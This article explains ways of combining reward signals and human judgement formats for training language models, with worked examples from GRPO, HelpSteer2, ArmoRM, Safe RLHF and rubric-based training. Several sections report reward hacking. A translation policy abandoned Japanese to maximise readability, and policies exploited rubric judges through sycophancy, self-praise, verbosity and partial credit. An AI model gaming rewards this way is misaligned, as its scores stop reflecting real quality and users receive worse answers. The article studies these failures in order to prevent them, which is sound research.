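This choice has become more important with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and GRPO adjusts each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average answers more likely. If a developer adds several rewards together before this adjustment, the reward that varies most dominates the total. For example, if two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardising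 each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this by training small models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with separate rewards for accuracy and readability. The readability reward varied more. With ordinary GRPO, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped writing Japanese and gave a short, simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model's translations over the original model's only 36% of the time. When the researchers standardised the two rewards separately, that share rose to 69%, with small gains in both scores.

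Standardising each reward separately can also preserve differences between answers that GRPO loses. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a later Nvidia paper, considers two answers scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. If the better answer passes one test and the other passes none, GRPO gives them values of 0.71 and −0.71. It gives the same values if the better answer passes both tests. Standardising each reward first doubles the values in the second case to 1.41 and −1.41. The paper applies the developer's weights after this step and reports better results than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding. The rewards came from automatic checks, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with noisy human ratings.

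Standardising the criteria could amplify noise. In HelpSteer2, a point of coherence would add 0.69 to the weighted total, a point of correctness 0.63 and a point of helpfulness 0.51. Coherence would count most per point, even though labellers agreed on it much less than on the other two. The effect could be worse within a small group of answers. If the reward model predicts coherence ratings between 3.90 and 3.92 for all of them, dividing by the tiny standard deviation makes meaningless differences as large as real ones. A developer could avoid this by using a fixed standard deviation from a large set of answers, or by setting a minimum standard deviation.

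Putting rewards on a common scale doesn't guarantee that the policy will follow their weights. Liu and colleagues found that if one reward is much easier to increase than another, the policy often concentrates on the easier one, even when the other has a larger weight.

### Length and complexity

A weighted sum assumes that more of a criterion is always better, or always worse. This is reasonable for correctness but not for complexity or verbosity. An expert may want technical language that would be useless to a child, and the right length depends on the question. HelpSteer2's instructions therefore treat complexity and verbosity ratings as descriptions, so a 4 isn't better than a 0.

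The RewardBench search nevertheless gave complexity a positive weight and verbosity a negative one. These weights may help to pick out answers that convey a lot in few words from a fixed set, but they would be easy to exploit as a reward. With the smaller model's weights, a policy that raised complexity from 2 to 4 would gain 1.1, more than from an extra point of correctness. Cutting verbosity from 2 to 0 would gain 0.8, enough to offset the loss of a full point of correctness from leaving something out. The score that Nvidia used for training keeps the weights for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but drops those for complexity and verbosity.

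Another approach is to set a target rating for each criterion, as Wang and colleagues did with SteerLM, which trains a policy to write answers that match requested ratings. They first used the reward model to rate the answers in a set of conversations, then trained the policy to produce each answer given the prompt and those ratings. They then asked the trained policy for 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 on complexity and verbosity. The first HelpSteer project had asked for 4 on everything. Answers in the newer dataset were about three times as long on average, and the researchers found that moderate targets now worked better. An improved version of SteerLM scored 8.28 on MT-Bench, the highest of the methods they tried.

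A reward could set a target with a penalty such as −0.4 × (verbosity − 2)². An answer rated 2 would lose nothing, and one rated 0 or 4 would lose 1.6. But the same target would apply to every prompt, including those that call for a one-word answer or a long report.

The other option is to change what labellers rate. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* defined verbosity for its crowd workers as how appropriate the length and level of detail were. Under that definition, a higher rating is always better, so a positive weight makes sense. However, the HelpSteer2 ratings used "verbosity" to mean the amount of detail, so a developer who combined the two kinds of judgement would be mixing different measures.

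### What Nvidia did next

Four months after HelpSteer2, *HelpSteer2-Preference* reported that a reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, against 92.4% for one trained on all five criteria. The gap is small, but the helpfulness-only model needed no weights. This is consistent with the overlap in the ratings, since helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same thing and a score based mostly on those two adds little to helpfulness alone. The five predictions are still useful for seeing why an answer scored badly, for instance that it was clear but wrong.

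For *HelpSteer3-Preference* in 2025, labellers gave an overall preference from −3 to 3 and a short reason for it. The criteria were now part of the instructions and weren't scored separately. Labellers judging code had to consider whether it was well commented and followed established style, and those judging non-English tasks had to penalise answers in the wrong language. Each labeller decided how much each criterion mattered, so a developer who later wants correctness to count for more can't simply change a weight.

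Nvidia still documents reward models that rate criteria separately. Its *Reward Models* page, part of the documentation for its data-filtering software, lists the 340-billion-parameter model with all five criteria and a smaller one that rates only helpfulness, correctness and coherence. But Nvidia has deprecated the hosted version of the larger model and tells users to switch to another, according to its *nemotron-4-340b-reward* page.

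## When does a fixed weighted sum fail, and what can replace it?

A fixed weighted sum lets a high rating on one criterion make up for a low rating on another. Suppose two answers explain how much of a medicine to take, and a developer combines their ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence using Nvidia's HelpSteer2 weights. One is correct but clumsy, and the other reads well but gets the dose wrong:

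- Correct but clumsy, rated 2, 4 and 2: 0.65 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.45 × 2 = 5.4
- Polished but wrong, rated 4, 2 and 4: 0.65 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.45 × 4 = 6.0

The wrong answer gets the higher score. A correctness weight above 1.1 would reverse the result, but it would also penalise trivial slips more heavily. The developer might want an answer rated 4, 3 and 4 to beat one rated 3, 4 and 3, which requires a correctness weight below 1.1. Changing the other weights doesn't help. The first two answers differ by exactly twice as much on every criterion as the second two, so any weighted sum that ranks the polished answer higher in one pair does so in both. This happens because the sum deducts the same amount for each point lost on a criterion, however serious the error already is.

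### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

Some answers can't win under any weights, even though no other answer is better on every criterion. Suppose a model writes three explanations of a tax rule, each rated from 0 to 4 for accuracy and readability. The three middle columns give each explanation's total score under different weights.

| Answer | Accuracy | Readability | Weights 0.8, 0.2 | Weights 0.5, 0.5 | Weights 0.2, 0.8 | Largest shortfall from 4 |
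|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Balanced | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Simplified | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3 |

Whatever the weights, the balanced answer scores 2.0 and the better of the other two scores at least 2.5. This is because the balanced answer lies below the straight line joining the other two on a graph of accuracy against readability, and only points on the outer edge can have the highest weighted sum.

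Chebyshev scoring judges each answer by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. With equal weights, the balanced answer wins because its largest shortfall is 2 instead of 3. *Divide and Learn* (2026), a paper on optimising several goals at once, notes that this method can reach trade-offs that a weighted sum can't, though in practice it may still miss some. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a paper on multi-objective reinforcement learning, compared the two methods in small simulated environments. Weighted sums struggled to find these trade-offs, while Chebyshev scoring found several but not all of them, even with 11 sets of weights.

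This matters if the developer cares about the quality of each answer, not just the average. A policy that gives the technical answer half the time and the simplified answer otherwise averages 2.5 on both criteria, which is better than the balanced answer. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so it does not discourage this mixture. But each reader gets only one answer, which is either hard to read or inaccurate.

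### Weights that depend on the prompt

The right weights also vary between prompts. Safety should count heavily for a question about mixing cleaning products but hardly at all for a request for help with algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that sets its weights separately for each prompt.

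ArmoRM first predicts an answer's ratings on 19 criteria, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and code style. The researchers took these criteria from eight datasets and converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. No answer had all 19 ratings, so the training loss ignored the missing ones.

Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the next step corrects for length:

corrected rating = rating − λ × verbosity rating

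The researchers chose λ for each criterion so that the corrected ratings had no rank correlation with verbosity across a large reference dataset. If λ is 0.5 for helpfulness, a long answer with a helpfulness rating of 0.8 and a verbosity rating of 0.9 drops to 0.35. A shorter answer with ratings of 0.7 and 0.4 drops to 0.50, so it now scores higher. Like Arena's style control, this correction can remove credit that longer answers deserve.

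Finally, a small gating network reads the prompt, but not the answer, and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The researchers trained this network on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Training therefore sets the weights to best predict which answer wins, rather than a developer deciding what should matter.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the comparison-trained reward model it started from and 89.3 for Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model, which is over 40 times as large. Wang and colleagues didn't report a version with fixed weights on the same 19 ratings, so the benefit of the gating network is unclear. ArmoRM also uses the same weights for all answers to a prompt, so it still compares those answers by a fixed weighted sum, and polish can still make up for a serious error.

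In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared ArmoRM with Skywork, a reward model with a single output. For each of four qualities, such as safety and correctness, Nadaf listed the ten network components that contributed most to each model's score. Skywork's lists were nearly the same for all four qualities, with an average overlap of 0.88 (1 means identical), while ArmoRM's overlapped by only 0.50 to 0.58. ArmoRM seems to rely on different components for different qualities.

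However, these contributions didn't show which components the score depended on. When Nadaf swapped a component's activity between a better and a worse answer, the effect on ArmoRM's score was almost unrelated to the component's apparent contribution (an average rank correlation of −0.03). This test used one pair of answers for each of three qualities. In another small test, ArmoRM rewarded confident wording and heavy formatting, while Skywork penalised both. That result is tentative because the test used only two pairs per feature.

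*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) provides better evidence that style can distort criterion ratings, using a reward model trained on HelpSteer2. Training one network on both ratings and comparisons reduced the problem.

### Thresholds and vetoes

With a threshold, one criterion counts only after an answer has met another. Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under a plain sum, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. The models first learned brevity, the easier goal, and their accuracy fell early in training. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit.

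The researchers then gave the length point only to correct answers, so a short wrong answer earned nothing. With their GDPO training method, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 57.7% with this rule and 53.1% without it. The share of answers over the length limit was also higher with the rule, at 12.3% compared with 0.2%, but still far below the original model's 85.6%.

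A veto is stricter than a penalty because it cancels all the other credit. Under a penalty, if a harmful statement loses an answer 2 points, the answer can still make up for it by gaining 3 points elsewhere. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses a veto for specified pitfalls.

Thresholds and vetoes work best when the check is reliable, as it is for an arithmetic problem with a known answer. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of good answers, a veto removes all their reward. And if every answer in a group fails, they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them.

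### Limits on average harm

Developers can also set a limit on harm and let training find the size of the penalty, instead of guessing a weight in advance like the 0.3 that Meta gave its safety reward. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The policy's reward is roughly

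helpfulness − λ × cost

λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. The crowdworkers also marked each answer as safe or harmful. These labels let the cost model put the boundary between safe and harmful answers at zero, whereas comparisons alone would leave its position arbitrary.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports the same rise and fall of λ in a related method. A looser limit made the policy more helpful but less harmless, so the developer still has to choose a trade-off, though an acceptable level of harm is easier to interpret than a weight. Developers with many goals can combine weights and limits. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses chosen weights for ordinary goals and adjustable multipliers for hard limits.

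At any moment, the policy is still training on a weighted sum, and the limit applies only to the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though one answer is seriously harmful. The method therefore lets good answers to some prompts offset a bad answer to another, rather than letting a good score on one criterion offset a bad score on another within the same answer.

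*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. Guaranteeing a smaller maximum violation requires a larger penalty, but the researchers used a moderate one in practice, which weakens the guarantee.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces general criteria with a list written for one prompt. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics by doctors to test models on 5,000 medical conversations. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and some criteria carry negative points because they describe mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual calculation:

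score = total points of the criteria met / total of the positive points

Results below 0 count as 0. The table applies this to an invented rubric for the message "My baby has a fever".

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says a baby under three months needs urgent care | 10 | yes | no | yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Gives advice on fluids | 4 | no | yes | yes |
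| Lists other warning signs | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | no | no | yes |
| Score | | 10/22 = 0.45 | 12/22 = 0.55 | 14/22 = 0.64 |

Aspirin can be dangerous for children, yet answer C scores highest. Answer B leaves out the most important advice and still beats answer A.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medicine and science. For each prompt, a stronger AI model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. For the weighted sum, the researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall 0.9.

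In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of using the weighted sum. This improved on training with a judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10 by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The researchers described fixed sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a generic list of criteria for all prompts.

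Much of the gain came from the reference answers. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the policy scored 23.9% after training on direct ratings and 31.7% when the judge was also given a reference answer. Rubrics based on reference answers raised the score to 35.9%, and rubrics written by people gave 34.8%. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and the final tests, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's biases.

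### How policies exploit rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, later tested how far a judge's mistakes can inflate such results. They trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then had three leading models from different companies check the verdicts. They measured how often all three checkers disagreed with the training judge on criteria it had just begun to credit.

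In medicine, the share of wrongly credited criteria rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge. The most common mistake was giving credit for a multi-part criterion when the answer met only one part. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity among the other ways that policies exploit judges.

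A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three checkers preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were partly responsible, since 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% went to checking accuracy or avoiding unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

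*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the failure to adding the scores together. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the sum raised its score on HealthBench's detailed medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of doctors' criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote over 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

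The researchers could see the problem before training. They edited the original model's answers and recorded the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice cost only 0.9, less than the change from a harmless paraphrase. They then trained policies with different rewards:

| Reward | Doctors' criteria | Detailed rubrics |
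|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, all required | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating using the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The last row shows ProRubric, the researchers' own method. It divides each rubric into two to five groups and adds a condition that makes a group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The simpler overall rating did as well here, although ProRubric recovered more of the loss in science.

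Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria, so adding them up caused part of the loss. But every policy in the table still scored far below the original model, probably because the criteria barely covered needless material. Imitating good answers, without reinforcement learning, reached 66.3 on the doctors' criteria and did about as well as ProRubric on the detailed rubrics, though it lowered scores on a science test.

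The damage also depended on the task. Training on a weighted sum lowered similar appropriateness scores in science and dialogue but raised them in writing. All these results come from AI judges, so a developer who applied them to medical advice would still need doctors to check the answers.

Developers can check for rubric gaming during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family regrade the policy's answers every 20 steps. A growing gap between the two judges' scores is a warning sign of gaming. The method also leaves out random criteria during training, so the policy gains less by exploiting any one of them.

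### Normalising before or after adding

Normalising scores (standardising them within a group, as GRPO does) before adding them, rather than after, can change which answer a policy learns from most. Suppose a policy writes three answers, and the developer gives equal weight to correctness (0 or 1) and detail (0 to 10).

| Answer | Correctness | Detail | Added, then normalised | Normalised, then added |
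|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 2 | −1.12 | −1.58 |

Adding first favours answer B, which is wrong but detailed, because detail varies more. Normalising first favours A, the only correct answer.

Liu and colleagues trained a small model to use tools. With GDPO, which normalises each reward before summing them, the model's average accuracy was 32.8%, and 80.7% of its outputs had the right format. With ordinary GRPO, which sums the rewards first, the figures were 30.2% and 76.3%. When they kept GRPO's order but left out the division by the standard deviation, none of the model's outputs had the right format.

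An AI judge's ratings are harder to weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge that scores each criterion by how much more likely it is to answer "yes" than "no". If meeting an easily checked criterion raises this score by 30 on average and meeting a vague one raises it by 10, the first counts three times as much, even with equal weights.

The researchers used correct labels to rescale the criteria so that meeting each one raised the score equally. This made the rankings worse. On one dataset, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because scaling up a criterion whose score rose only slightly when it was met also magnified its noise.

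Fan and colleagues got better rankings by capping each criterion's score at the group's typical high and low values, which stops one extreme score from deciding the result. They defined the correct ranking by counting how many criteria each answer met, so a harmful answer would rank first if it met the most criteria.

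## Is it better to collect comparisons, ratings or thumbs?

Ratings and comparisons have worked about equally well for training reward models when the same people judged the same answers, and using both has worked slightly better. It's harder to say how thumbs compare, because they haven't been tested directly against the other two.

### Rating and comparing the same answers

Most datasets contain only one kind of judgement, so if reward models trained on two formats perform differently, the cause may be the prompts, the answers or the labellers instead of the format. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by having the same labellers rate and compare the same answers. Labellers first rated both answers from 0 to 4, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). They could reject both answers as invalid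 but couldn't declare a tie.

As with HelpSteer2's ratings, the researchers kept only the three closest judgements for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where these were more than 2 points apart. Together with removing pairs whose average was a tie, this raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

This filter also helped the reward model. Putting the disputed 10% back lowered its score on RewardBench from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every labeller's judgement lowered it to 92.3. But each RewardBench prompt has one answer marked as better, so the benchmark can't measure what the filter loses on questions where people reasonably differ.

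Labellers still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons capture finer differences than ratings. Much of this agreement could be chance, though, because labellers with no real preference still had to pick a side. If three labellers each pick a slight winner at random, all three agree a quarter of the time. With five labellers, at least three always agree, and the filter keeps those three. If a fifth of the pairs had five labellers and the rest had three, random choices would produce a "consistent" preference about 40% of the time. The instructions also told labellers to choose the shorter answer when otherwise tied, which would create agreement about something trivial.

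A better test is whether a model learns anything from comparisons that it doesn't learn from ratings. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner, then used DPO to train a Llama 3.1 model on either the real comparisons or the converted ratings. Before DPO, the model scored 38.1% on AlpacaEval, a test judged by GPT-4 Turbo with a correction for length. Training on the real comparisons raised the score to 40.4%, while training on the converted ratings lowered it to 32.6%. This is good evidence that developers who plan to train on comparisons should collect them directly.

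### Three ways to use the strength of a preference

The plain pairwise loss ignores how strongly labellers preferred the winner. Wang and colleagues compared it with two losses that use this information. If Δ is the reward model's score gap (chosen minus rejected) and m is the strength from 1 to 3, the three losses are:

- Plain: −log sigmoid(Δ)
- Margin: −log sigmoid(Δ − m)
- Scaled: −m × log sigmoid(Δ)

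Suppose labellers judged answer A much better than answer B, so m is 3. The table shows the loss, and how strongly training pushes the scores apart, when the reward model scores A higher than B by 1 and by 3.

| Loss function | Loss at gap 1 | Push at gap 1 | Loss at gap 3 | Push at gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

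At a gap of 1, the margin and scaled losses both push about three times as hard as the plain loss. At a gap of 3, the scaled loss barely pushes, but the margin loss still pushes at half strength because it only becomes small when the gap is well above 3. Wang and colleagues worry that this could move the reward model away from correct predictions. It can't do that for the pair itself, since the push always widens the gap in the right direction, but pairs that the model already ranks correctly keep a large influence on training.

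The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a strong preference three times in the data, so the scores no longer reflect only how often labellers pick each response. Suppose two labellers find A slightly better and a third finds B much better, and each judgement is a separate training example. The plain loss leads to a predicted two-thirds chance that a labeller picks A. The scaled loss gives B a weight of 3 against 2 for A, which leads to a predicted 60% chance for B, although most labellers chose A.

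### How small the differences were

The best reward model trained only on ratings, which used just the helpfulness ratings, scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The table shows the scores of the models trained on comparisons, some of which started from an ordinary language model and others from the rating-based reward model.

| Loss function | Comparisons only | Ratings first, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
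| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best models trained on each format alone differ by 0.3 points, or about nine of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, which is less than the random error of about ±0.9 points on each score. For each result, the researchers tried several learning rates and saved versions of the model, then reported the best RewardBench score, which probably inflates all the results. When they removed 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, the best model's score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, a bigger change than the gap between the formats.

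These results therefore don't show that either format is better. Wang and colleagues conclude much the same, and add that training on comparisons should take into account the strength of each preference. The benefit of combining the formats is plausible but small, and it depended on the order. Training on comparisons first and ratings second gave 92.2. The researchers explain that comparison scores can range from about −35 to 5, so the model starts far from the 0-to-4 rating scale it has to learn.

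### Do people's ratings contradict their comparisons?

*Peering Through Preferences* reported that ratings and comparisons disagreed about 60% of the time. Thirteen people gave the ratings and a different 13 made the comparisons, so this result doesn't show people contradicting themselves, although later papers have sometimes described it that way.

Most of the disagreements also involved ties. When the researchers converted ratings into winners and ties, the two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of 500 pairs. For another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners for 14.2%, which is a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner.

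People using the same format disagree with each other about as much as ratings disagree with comparisons. Ratings and comparisons agreed 63% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. By the same measure, one person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others' 62.7% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 63% pools several people's judgements on both sides, which should make agreement easier. Still, ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the conflict between the formats.

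People aren't fully consistent even within one format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged the same pairs in two sessions and preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", but 75 comparisons are too few to be sure of that difference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that typical annotators in two public datasets scored similar prompts inconsistently. If people repeat their own preferences only 68% of the time when comparing answers, their ratings are unlikely to agree with their comparisons much more often.

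In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked the same 15 specialists to judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, first with ratings from 1 to 5 and then, after a two-day break, with comparisons. Each painting had five judges. All five gave the same verdict on 42.4% of the pairs when they compared the paintings directly, but on only 28.7% when the researchers derived the verdicts from ratings. The specialists used the rating scale very differently from one another, even with reference paintings to consult. One gave the lowest or highest mark 10% of the time, and another 81% of the time.

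This shows that experts agree with one another more when they compare than when they rate, at least for paintings, but not how often one expert's ratings and comparisons conflict. *HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closer to measuring that for chatbot answers. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference, but labellers gave both judgements in the same task and could easily keep them consistent. A stronger test would have the same people judge the same answers in both formats on different days.

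The format can also change the outcome of an evaluation. *Peering Through Preferences* trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained one 5.0. The researchers concluded that each evaluation format favours reward models trained on the same format. The first result supports this, but a gap of 0.7 points on 553 prompts is too small to show that rating favours the rating-trained model.

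### Comparisons also pick up irrelevant differences

Asking judges to pick a winner draws their attention to small differences, whether or not those differences matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this with AI judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025). They rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, then asked the judges again. The preferred answer changed in about 35% of cases when the judges compared answers, and in 9% when they rated them.

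In another test, the judges were supposed to assess only how well answers followed the formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed them equally well. The judges gave equal ratings to 85% to 93% of the pairs but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. Ratings were clearly better here, but because they produce so many ties, they could also miss small improvements that matter. The results may not carry over to people, since the judges were AI models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

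### Training on both formats at once

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* introduced SMORM, a reward model that learns from both comparisons and ratings. It adds two small output layers to one language model. The first produces a single score and is trained on comparisons, using the plain loss. The second predicts ratings on several criteria and is trained using squared error. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, so both kinds of judgement shape the shared network. The comparisons and ratings don't have to cover the same answers.

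Adding HelpSteer2's ratings of about 20,000 answers to 40,000 comparisons raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model's single score from 64.2 to 71.0. Training on 400,000 comparisons without ratings gave only 68.2. Comparisons also improved the rating outputs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, adding 40,000 comparisons raised the accuracy of those outputs from 66.0 to 79.9.

The combined versions were always trained on more data than the versions they were compared with, so some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than from mixing formats. The 400,000-comparison result suggests that quantity isn't the whole explanation, but HelpSteer2's ratings may be better data. A fairer test would give comparisons alone, ratings alone and a mixture the same labelling budget each.

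Zhao and colleagues combined the formats differently, using comparisons to set the order and a few ratings to set the scale. For each group of 50 paintings and each quality, they chose three to six paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on. They then fitted scores to the comparisons while pulling these anchor paintings towards their ratings, and converted each fitted score q to the 1-to-5 scale:

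final score = 1 + 4 × sigmoid(a × q + b)

The anchors determine a and b. With a = 1 and b = 0, a fitted score of 0 becomes 3.0 and a fitted score of 1 becomes 3.9. The final scores from an Elo-based method and a Bradley-Terry-based method differed by 0.16 on average with anchors and 0.28 without them.

The experts spent about 108 hours on the comparisons and about 7 on the ratings, mainly because 50 paintings form 1,225 possible pairs and the experts judged half of them. The balance is quite different when a prompt has only two answers, since one comparison then replaces two ratings.

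### Inferring strength without asking for it

Labellers may not report the strength of their preferences reliably. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer it from signs such as how quickly a labeller chose or how many labellers agreed. Some people are faster than others, so the method compares response times only within groups of comparisons made by the same labeller. It ranks the comparisons in each group by inferred strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps.

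For two comparisons with score gaps s₁ (stronger) and s₂ (weaker), the predicted probability of the ranking is

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The 1 in the formula represents an imaginary comparison with no gap, which always ranks last, so training pushes both real gaps above zero. If the reward model gives the stronger preference a gap of 1.7 and the weaker one 0.5, the probability of the correct ranking is 0.42. If the gaps were swapped, it would be 0.17, and training would push them towards the correct order. With only one comparison in the group, the formula becomes the ordinary sigmoid.

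The researchers tested this on MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements of each pair. Using agreement between labellers to measure the strength of a preference raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points over the plain loss. Using labellers' stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times didn't help, perhaps because labellers also had to fill in other fields while being timed.

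Agreement was the most useful signal, but measuring it took four judgements per pair. Although the method matched the plain loss with about 30% fewer pairs, a developer who would otherwise collect one judgement per pair would still need many more judgements in total. Asking labellers how strongly they preferred a response seemed to help in *HelpSteer2-Preference* but barely helped here, perhaps because MultiPref's two levels, "slight" and "clear", were too coarse.

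Even a reliable measure of strength may not show how much an improvement matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine one model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another that improves the style on two. The second wins two of three comparisons, but most people would want the first. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only data on which output people prefer can always find the best model, because such data don't show how to weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another.

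In one study, labellers made over 25,000 judgements of how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They said this took 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. Some advantage was expected, since only the first model had seen any amounts, but the result does show that the amounts weren't just noise. The payments were hypothetical, and someone with no medical knowledge may not offer much to fix a dangerous medical error.

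### Where thumbs fit

None of these studies collected thumbs, and the 2024 tests of KTO used labels made from comparisons instead of real clicks. *Peering Through Preferences* suggests that yes-or-no labels may suit mathematical proofs, where each step is either right or wrong, but it didn't test this.

A direct test would use answers that real users had the chance to give a thumbs up or down. Labellers would rate and compare a random sample of the same answers, and the developer would train a policy on each kind of judgement at equal cost. Without such a test, the entries for thumbs below rest on indirect evidence.

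| Format | Labelling cost | What it identifies | Typical bias | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | One judgement per pair, but many pairs if there are many answers | The order of answers to one prompt, and the strength of preference if labellers give it | Style or length can decide close contests | Ranking models; training reward models for reinforcement learning |
| Ratings | One judgement per answer, plus clear instructions for using the scale | Quality on a fixed scale that works across prompts | People use the scale differently and give many equal ratings | Filtering training data; finding out why an answer is weak |
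| Thumbs | Almost nothing per click, but few users click | Whether a user who clicked liked one answer | Clicks reflect tone, timing and who chooses to click | Monitoring new releases; finding answers for labellers to check |

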